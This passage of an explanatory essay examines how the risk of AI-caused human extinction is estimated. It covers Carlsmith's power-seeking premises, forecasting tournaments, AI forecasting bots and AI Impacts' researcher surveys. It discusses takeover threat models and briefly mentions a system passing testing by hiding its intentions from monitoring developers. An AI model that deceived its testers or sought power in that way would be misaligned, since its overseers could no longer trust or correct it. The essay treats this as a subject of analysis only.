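| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of all six | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith based the first estimate on his general forecast of AI progress, and the second on his expectation that many jobs would need a system that could plan and understand its situation. He was least sure how to think about the third. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But a developer only needs the system to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and the developer can restrict and monitor it. A system could pass testing by hiding its intentions, but only if it cared about being deployed and nobody caught it.

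For the fourth premise, he reasoned that if unsafe systems are tempting to use, some less cautious company or government will probably use them, and competitors will feel pressure to follow. But he also expected smaller accidents to give some warning first. Multiplying the first four figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, or about a 14% chance of high-impact power-seeking by 2070. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from permanent loss of control, so he gave the fifth premise only 40%. That lowers the total to about 5%, and the sixth premise hardly changes it.

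Carlsmith described these numbers as unstable. His low and high estimates for every premise gave results from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 his own estimate had risen above 10%. He also had doubts from the outside view, because the story felt like one very specific way things could go and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, and Carlsmith gave them 21%. With the fourth premise included, the figures were close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what happens once AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage. The superforecasters thought people would almost certainly regain control, while Carlsmith thought they might well not. They also disagreed about whether a permanent loss of human power would be an existential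 catastrophe. That is partly an ethical question, so forecasting skill may not help much with it.

Even if progress in AI since 2021 has made the first premise certain, Carlsmith's estimate rises only from 5% to 8%, provided nothing else changes.

### Whether long chains mislead

Multiplying the probabilities is valid, provided that each is conditional on the earlier steps having occurred. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls such a product "an accounting identity, not a risk estimate". The product can be no better than the probabilities that go into it, and Carlsmith lists three ways a long chain of steps might distort those probabilities or the product.

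When estimating a later step, people may fail to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. Someone who finds the fifth premise absurd may be picturing today's world instead of one in which AI systems have already sought power and caused enormous damage. People are also reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so each extra step lowers the total. Ten practically guaranteed steps, each rated at 90%, give a total of 35%. A catastrophe could also happen by some other route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions one in which people permanently lose control through gradual changes in institutions rather than a sudden disaster. Carlsmith accepts that his total is a lower bound for this reason, and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit his premises.

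He replies that a single overall guess can hide how many things have to happen. To check his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence, since he already knew the longer version's answer, and he admits that the exercise doesn't do much to remove bias.

The superforecasters' answers are a somewhat better test. Their median estimate for the whole scenario was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the separate premises. We would expect this gap if long chains of premises push estimates down, although the product of a group's medians can also differ from the median of each person's own product. Even 1% is well below Carlsmith's 5%.

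Some reviewers of Carlsmith's report raised the deeper objection that safety also requires many things to go right. Suppose humanity must find a reliable way to control advanced AI, persuade every leading developer to use it, stop careless latecomers, and keep the method working as systems improve. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance that all four happen is 41%, which seems to leave a 59% chance of disaster. The same person could easily find both this chain and Carlsmith's reasonable, even though they lead to very different estimates of the risk.

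Carlsmith restated his premises to describe a good outcome and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. But he kept the same steps, so only one of them had to fail for the outcome to be good, whereas the reviewers' version needs every safeguard to succeed. Which version is right depends on whether people can recover from a failure. If other developers can contain a careless one, the third safeguard isn't necessary and the 59% is too high. If a single failure is permanent, Carlsmith's chain probably leaves out many routes to disaster. Recovery was also what the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed about most, when they assessed the fifth premise.

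A chain's result also depends on how the forecaster treats uncertainty about each step. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when the plausible values for a step differ by factors of ten or more. If each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 50%, the four possible products are 0.01%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 25%. Their mean is 6.5% but their median is only 0.5%, so in three of the four cases the risk is much lower than the mean. Bates's best estimate for catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%. But the mean is the right number for a bet on a single event, because the 25% case is as likely as any of the others and accounts for nearly all the risk.

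Splitting the problem into steps doesn't force people to agree. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which also finds no precedents or close analogies for AI, divides the risk into four parts. In a scenario it associates with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the first part has a probability of 50% and the other three 1% each, which puts the overall risk below 0.01%. The steps do show where two people disagree, which their overall guesses alone would not.

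### Giving up on the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, start from the same lack of precedent and reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities at all. They reason that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and they see only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic.

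The first is induction from past cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, where using a different data set might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept Tetlock's point that political crises have comparable cases too, but they think AI extinction is far less comparable to past events. They say we can't learn from extinct animals or industrial accidents whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

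The second way is deduction from a theory, which works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, while physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how big an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory covers technology and politics. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, and that experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers to use in them. Carlsmith's chain would not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because each of its inputs is a personal judgment.

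That leaves subjective estimates, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a forecaster's accuracy on elections may not carry over to AI extinction, and that accuracy scores are almost no guide to how well someone estimates tiny risks. In their example, forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does too, but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If the two answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that F would get the better Brier score.

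The trillion figure depends heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred reveals G's habit, and because F and G answer different questions, the effect of luck on their scores is much larger than the effect of that habit. Suppose instead that they answer the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and ε, where ε is G's 1% minimum. G's expected disadvantage per question is then ε²/3, and the variance of the difference between their scores is about ε³/3. The number of questions needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the disadvantage, which is 3/ε. Roughly 800 questions would be enough. So a tournament devoted to rare events could detect people who exaggerate small risks, though ordinary tournaments can't. Even then, skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to forecasting AI extinction.

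Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so a forecaster who finds a wide range of probabilities plausible has a reason to report a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. They think the burden of proof lies with people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions.

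They don't object to forecasting AI's progress on realistic tasks or its effects on the economy, where forecasters can build a track record. For extinction, they want policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger.

One reader replied that uncertainty also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know that restrictions would increase it. And if policies must be helpful when the risk is negligible, surely they should also be helpful when it is high. This is a good reply to their advice, but it doesn't answer their criticism of the numbers. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of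 Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability can express a degree of belief about a one-off event. But they don't deny that people can assign such probabilities. They say that the evidence doesn't support these particular ones.

Defenders of forecasting point out that "negligible" is also a forecast, just a vague one. A number lets readers work out what else the forecaster must believe. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of AI extinction at 0.1% but would raise it to 5% after an AI-assisted attack that shut down a national power grid. Today's 0.1% has to be a weighted average of the chances with and without such an attack, so the skeptic can't consistently give the attack more than a 2% chance. If the attack happens, it counts against the skeptic long before anyone can check the forecast of extinction.

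Another reader raised a problem with both high and low estimates. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody tries to deflect them. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A forecaster may put the risk at 1% because they expect people to take great care. A government that relaxed its precautions because of that estimate would remove some of the care it assumed. To be useful for policy, a forecast has to state what it assumes people will do.

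Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the estimates, but they say that anyone who gives the numbers some weight should rely on the forecasting experts over the AI experts, because past research found that people with training in forecasting outperform specialists in the subject.

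## The case for trusting proven generalist forecasters

Most of that research comes from one competition. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran with thousands of volunteers, won every year.

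*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years, when the volunteers forecast 199 events. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a team, and to take or skip a 45-minute lesson on probability. The lesson taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates and watch out for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers picked 60 of the most accurate people, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters and put them in five teams of twelve.

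The table gives average Brier scores for the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The project added up the squared errors for both outcomes, so its scores are twice what the method used for Anna and Ben would give. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
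| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In their first week with a question, the superforecasters were already about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in the last week, when most of the news was in. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that frequent updating was the best behavioural predictor of accuracy, and that superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against an overall average of 1.8. A forecast about 2100 can't benefit from last-minute news, so the first-week scores are the better guide for AI risk, and they suggest that a good part of the superforecasters' skill doesn't depend on such news.

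The gains from training and teamwork are solid because people were randomly assigned to them. The superforecasters' lead is harder to interpret because the top performers all went into elite teams, leaving no equally good people working alone for comparison, and because they worked much harder than everyone else. Luck can't explain much of the lead, though. Lucky people fall back towards the average, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters as a group didn't, two years in a row. Membership did change, with about 70% keeping their status from one year to the next, according to Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

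The project also gave its volunteers about two hours of psychological and political tests. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that the better forecasters scored higher on intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Of these, only political knowledge is specific to a subject, which gives some reason to hope that forecasting skill carries over to other fields.

### Why averaging helps, and when it doesn't

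Suppose each forecaster is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, as often too high as too low. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of n forecasts has a typical error of 10/√n. A hundred people get within about 1 point. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is

10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Averaging forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error to 5.7 points and averaging a hundred reduces it to 5.1, but no crowd can get it below 5.

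One of the project's questions shows how forecasters can share an error. In September 2011 it asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and went lower as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One surprise doesn't discredit a 20% forecast, but averaging didn't help here because the teams had all reasoned in much the same way. If eighty superforecasters all assume that the world changes slowly, taking their median won't correct for that assumption.

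The project's best formula took the geometric mean of the forecasters' odds, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 100%. It beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

The last step, called extremizing, makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds a different piece of evidence that triples the odds of the event. Each of them says 75%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would put the odds at 27 to 1, or 96%, so the average is too low given the group's combined evidence. If all three had read the same article, 75% would be right.

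For rare events, extremizing can move the forecast the wrong way. If the three forecasters instead start from 0.1% and each finds separate evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, each will forecast about 1%. Pooling their evidence multiplies the odds by a thousand and gives about 50%, but the project's formula would push the 1% closer to zero. The researchers could tune the formula because they had hundreds of resolved questions to test it on, and nobody has a comparable set for extinction.

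### Why ask generalists about AI

The main argument for trusting superforecasters is that they have been scored on hundreds of questions and done well. An AI researcher can hold a mistaken view of the distant future for a whole career without ever being scored on it. Expertise alone is a poor substitute for such a record, at least in politics. Tetlock ran an earlier and smaller tournament for experts from 1987 to 2003, and Kokotajlo reports that many of them did worse than chance and that simple extrapolations of past trends beat them all.

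Generalists also have less personal stake in the answer. A safety researcher's job presupposes that AI could be dangerous, and an engineer at an AI company is paid to build it. Most superforecasters previously forecast things like elections and oil prices, and they wouldn't lose income or friends by changing their minds about AI. But people with no stake in a subject have little reason to spend years studying it.

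The third argument is that these forecasters tend to start from base rates. Forecasters in the project could tag their explanations with the principles from their training that they had used. Kokotajlo notes that only one principle, looking for comparison classes, had a significant positive correlation with accuracy. Even good forecasters can pick the wrong class. A member of Samotsvety, a small group with a strong record, put 81% on the US Supreme Court overturning a North Carolina ruling that it then upheld. In a post-mortem, the member declined to call this bad luck and partly blamed a base rate that wasn't specific enough.

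### Short questions and few comparisons

The superforecasters earned their record on questions very different from whether humanity will go extinct by 2100. IARPA's questions mostly ran for less than a year, and its staff chose questions with reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo thinks the project's lessons are probably general truth-finding skills, but warns that world events seem somewhat predictable two years ahead and much less so five, ten or twenty years ahead.

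These records may also favour forecasters who tend to predict that nothing will happen. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, as do about 70% across the whole site. Leaning towards the status quo works well on such questions and may work well for AI too, but a forecaster who leaned that way for bad reasons would have earned the same score.

Superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when the project's researchers rounded them to the nearest 10%, so the finer distinctions carried information. But this doesn't show that superforecasters are skilled at estimating very small probabilities. The tournament medians for AI extinction, 0.38% and 3%, both round to zero on that scale.

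The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than commonly believed. Superforecasters are often said to have outperformed intelligence analysts, who had access to secret information, by 30%. In 2022, two researchers at the consultancy Arb looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts. Their review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022), found that the 30% figure was for the Good Judgment Project's best formula for combining forecasts. A reader pointed out that the formula had used forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The project's researchers had also selected the formula after seeing the results. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts' own market, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.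 Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst.

The analysts may not have been experts on what they were forecasting. As another reader noted, a specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

The Arb researchers found only one fair comparison, between a crowd of forecasters and a crowd of experts. It is still unpublished, and the forecasters won by about 3%. The researchers suspect that expertise helps more in a complex field like machine learning, and they give a 40% chance that AI professionals who enjoy forecasting would be a better source there than generalists. A large discount on expert opinion about AI therefore needs some support beyond the 30% claim, although none of this shows that experts are better than superforecasters.

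### Samotsvety's 25%

Groups with good records on short questions disagree widely about AI, so a good record does not reliably lead to the right answer. Samotsvety (2022) published its forecasts in September 2022, while the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament was still running. Eleven members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25% overall, with individual answers ranging from 3% to 91.5%. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 2.13%. The odds are about 1 to 3 for Samotsvety and 1 to 46 for the superforecasters, which differ by a factor of 15.

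Samotsvety's members are experienced forecasters. The founders began as a team on a forecasting platform. Misha Yagudin reports that a team including him got a relative score there four times better than the designated team of top forecasters. The founders then invited others with very strong records, a few of whom are superforecasters.

Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since a takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the tournament. A catastrophe could also happen without a takeover, for example if terrorists used AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Samotsvety also assumed that no other catastrophe would come before AI capable of a takeover, but even a 5% chance of one would lower the 25% estimate only to about 24%.

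Samotsvety and Good Judgment's superforecasters can be compared more closely on Carlsmith's scenario, in which power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. Nearly all the Samotsvety forecasters seemed to give it at least 5%, and many gave 10% or more. Good Judgment's panel didn't answer that exact question, but multiplying its medians for the first five premises gives 0.5%, and working back from its overall estimate of 1% gives 2.5%. Samotsvety's figures come from an informal recollection of a discussion, but they are at least two, and perhaps twenty, times as high as Good Judgment's for the same outcome and date.

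Who joined the group clearly matters. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections, and several were already deeply involved in effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. The five members who had not been deeply involved in the movement gave 14% instead of 25%. That halves the odds, but they are still about seven times as high as the tournament superforecasters'. Five people are a tiny sample, though, and they had chosen to spend their time with colleagues who took the risk seriously.

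The effect of study time is the hardest to isolate. Most members had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and they discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. The superforecasters in the tournament had months, but they also had to cover nuclear war and other dangers. Studying the arguments for longer may make good forecasters more worried, but people who are already worried are more willing to read a long report on AI takeover. Good Judgment's panel also worked through the same premises together, and its estimates stayed low. To separate the effect of study from that of self-selection, someone would have to randomly assign some forecasters to study the question for longer.

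The two groups also had different expectations about AI progress. Samotsvety gave AGI a 32% chance within 20 years, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 13% by 2070 on nearly the same definition. But their risk estimates were far apart even assuming AGI by 2070: Samotsvety put existential catastrophe from AI at 38%, or 23% among the five, and the superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1%. The outcomes again differ, but that difference would have to explain a large gap.

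The Samotsvety member who compiled the group's forecasts would give them more weight than a superforecaster aggregate, but admits to being biased. Readers can't choose between the two groups by track record, because both have good records on questions unlike this one.

### Machine forecasters

AI systems now have forecasting records too. *ForecastBench* (2024) is a benchmark that generates 1,000 questions about future events and updates them regularly, so no model can have read the answers in advance. On a sample of 200 questions, expert human forecasters clearly beat the best language model.

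By July 2026 superforecasters had lost nearly all of their lead over AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of several systems is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On the market and forecasting-site questions, which often call for judgment about one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. The institute said its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

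Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from individuals who worked largely alone and barely updated. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and the original experiments showed that teams do better. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services. It also suspects that the models copied market prices, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

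In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark did significantly worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it after he corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by repeating it.

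Metaculus runs a comparison between bots and professional forecasters that avoids several of these problems. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picks for their records on the site, answer new questions each season. They can discuss the questions with each other, and the bots can't see their forecasts. The score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened, so zero is a tie.

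| Season | Team of ten best bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the difference was about a quarter of one percent by that summer, far too small to distinguish from chance. The professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals had beaten every individual bot, although the bot and professional teams nearly tied. Pooling forecasts therefore seems to help the bots more, perhaps because the professionals have already seen one another's forecasts.

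Adding more bots to a team doesn't keep improving its accuracy. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, against −0.26 for the best ten. Weak entries explain part of the gap, but many bots also use the same model, so their forecasts are far from independent. In spring, the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered Metaculus's survey were all using recent versions of GPT-5.

These contests show that AI systems can now do what made superforecasters valuable on questions that resolve within months, but they are little evidence about forecasts for 2100. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI systems have an enormous advantage because they can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit historical base rates. He says a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. But there is no such historical record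 for human extinction caused by AI, and a model that searches for one will mostly find the same published estimates that people have been arguing about.

The language models' success also weakens one argument for the superforecasters' low estimates. If accuracy on short-term questions is the reason to trust the superforecasters' 2.13% for an AI catastrophe, it is also a reason to give weight to the leading language models, four of which forecast 12.3% in September 2026.

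## The case for asking AI experts, and how wording changes their answers

The case for asking AI experts is that the less history a technology has, the more a forecast has to rely on how the technology works, and AI researchers know more about how AI works than anyone else. Suppose a company wants to know how often its new battery will catch fire. While it has only a prototype, there are no fires to count, and a chemist who knows what happens when the cell overheats is probably a better guide than someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections. Once the company has sold ten million batteries, it can count the fires, and the chemist has little to add.

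The comparison is imperfect because the chemist has watched cells burn in a laboratory, whereas no AI researcher has observed an AI catastrophe. Much of what would have to happen for a capable AI system to cause human extinction is also outside computer science. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could regain control, which depends on governments and armies as well as software. An AI researcher's knowledge is most useful for Carlsmith's earlier premises, such as the one about how hard it is to build a system that won't seek power.

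Individual experts also disagree too much for any one of them to serve as an anchor. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun puts it near zero. In September 2026 the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Surveying thousands of experts adds no data about extinction, but it shows which views are common and how much they vary.

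### Four questions about extinction

The main survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. It offered payment and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". 2,778 people took part, or 15%.

Everyone who finished the survey answered two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. One asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. For the other question, AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of three versions. The table gives the results from *Thousands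 of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" results, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
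| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so the question about losing control should have a lower median than the broader question about extinction from AI. Its median was twice as high. The doubling overstates the inconsistency, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the group says 10% or more. The share who gave such answers was 47% on the broad question and 51% on the narrow one, and a difference that small could be chance.

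Answers to the broad question varied widely around the headline median of 5%. The mean was 16.2% because some respondents gave very high probabilities. Many respondents were also unsure whether the results would be good or bad. Although 68% thought good results were more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance. Of the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good results at least a 5% chance.

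The 5% covers "severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, because AI Impacts wanted to include any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. The AI experts' 3% in the 2022 tournament covered extinction alone, and only until 2100.

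### Sixty-nine years from a change of wording

AI Impacts also asked when machines would overtake people, and it worded the question in two ways. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

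The survey's designers don't know why the two groups' forecasts differed by 69 years. The group asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that could hardly explain such a large gap.

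A subtler change, asking for probabilities instead of years, also had a large effect. Half of the respondents named the years by which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both versions. But the date by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 17 years away when respondents named years and 34 when they gave probabilities.

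The extinction answers are similarly puzzling. The mean was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes and 16.2% when they answered a single question about extinction or disempowerment. For the five-way question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised their answers. Some may have counted disempowerment as merely bad. But people probably also give each outcome less when they divide a fixed total among five than when a question draws their attention to one disaster.

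### A snapshot from 2023

Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved only one year in the previous six. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every published round since 2016, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. As a group, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner but did not come to think it more dangerous.

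AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said results were coming soon, but it doesn't appear to have published them. Opinion has probably changed since. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 what rate of progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower than the current rate and 39% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the increase in support for a slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Researchers may also want a slowdown without expecting extinction.

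### Who answered

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not take part, even a small bias in who responded could change the median. On the five-way question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad results at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were just 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, they would make up slightly less than half of all researchers, and the true median would be below 5%. Such bias has less effect on the finding that many researchers see a serious risk. Even if those who gave at least 10% on the broad extinction question were three times as likely to take part as everyone else, they would still be about 23% of the field.

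AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which means few people quit over the questions about extinction. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the medians would still be 5%. Women were less likely to respond and tended to expect less extreme results, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with first degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher estimates of risk, so their low response rate would have lowered the result.

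The best evidence that campaigners aren't responsible for the median estimate comes from respondents who had given the subject little thought. AI Impacts asked how much respondents had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

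*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from an audience that really was self-selected, people attending an event at Harvard. Their median answer before the event was in the range of 40–60%. The wording differed somewhat and the question offered ranges instead of a blank box, but the AI researchers' results look nothing like this.

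Even so, the median has not been 5% in every survey. A separate team surveyed researchers from two of the same conferences in 2019 and got a response rate of about 20%. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the respondents' median probability for an extremely bad result was 2%.

Other critics suspect that the survey samples the wrong people. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't do extra work for strangers. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she told Scientific American that such surveys may attract junior people with less email to answer, and that this one left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Seniority, however, made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts has a weaker response to the point about ethics conferences, whose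 attendees may well worry about different things.

The result from people who had barely thought about the subject also weakens the case for asking AI researchers, which rests on their knowledge of how AI works. If researchers who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines give the same 5% as everyone else, the estimate may not depend much on technical knowledge. Respondents who had thought more about the risks did give somewhat higher estimates, but people who already find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

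### What the questions take for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answers to those questions could support alarming conclusions.

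The objection applies to the five-way question. But the three other questions about extinction didn't require that assumption, and their medians were no lower. Half the respondents also considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction. Still, any question that asks for the probability of extinction makes extinction seem worth considering.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to defend their numbers. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and later regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. The missing reasoning is a real weakness because readers can't reject a particular premise behind a bare 5%, as they can with Carlsmith's argument.

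AI Impacts largely accepts this and calls the forecasts rough estimates. Grace still defends the survey, partly because it disproved the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to decide whether to speed up a technology or regulate it, and either decision depends on a guess about the future. She thinks the stated guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. That is a good reason to run the survey, but a weaker reason to start a forecast from 5%.

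### Asking researchers what worries them

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject asking researchers for probabilities. They argue that doing so treats researchers as having special access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In mid-2024, they instead asked researchers to write a sentence about the one thing that most worried them about AI, then sorted 3,718 answers into categories.

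Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. The most common concerns were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The control of AI, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment had their own categories. Together with existential risk, these made up at most 12% of answers, since one answer could count in up to three categories.

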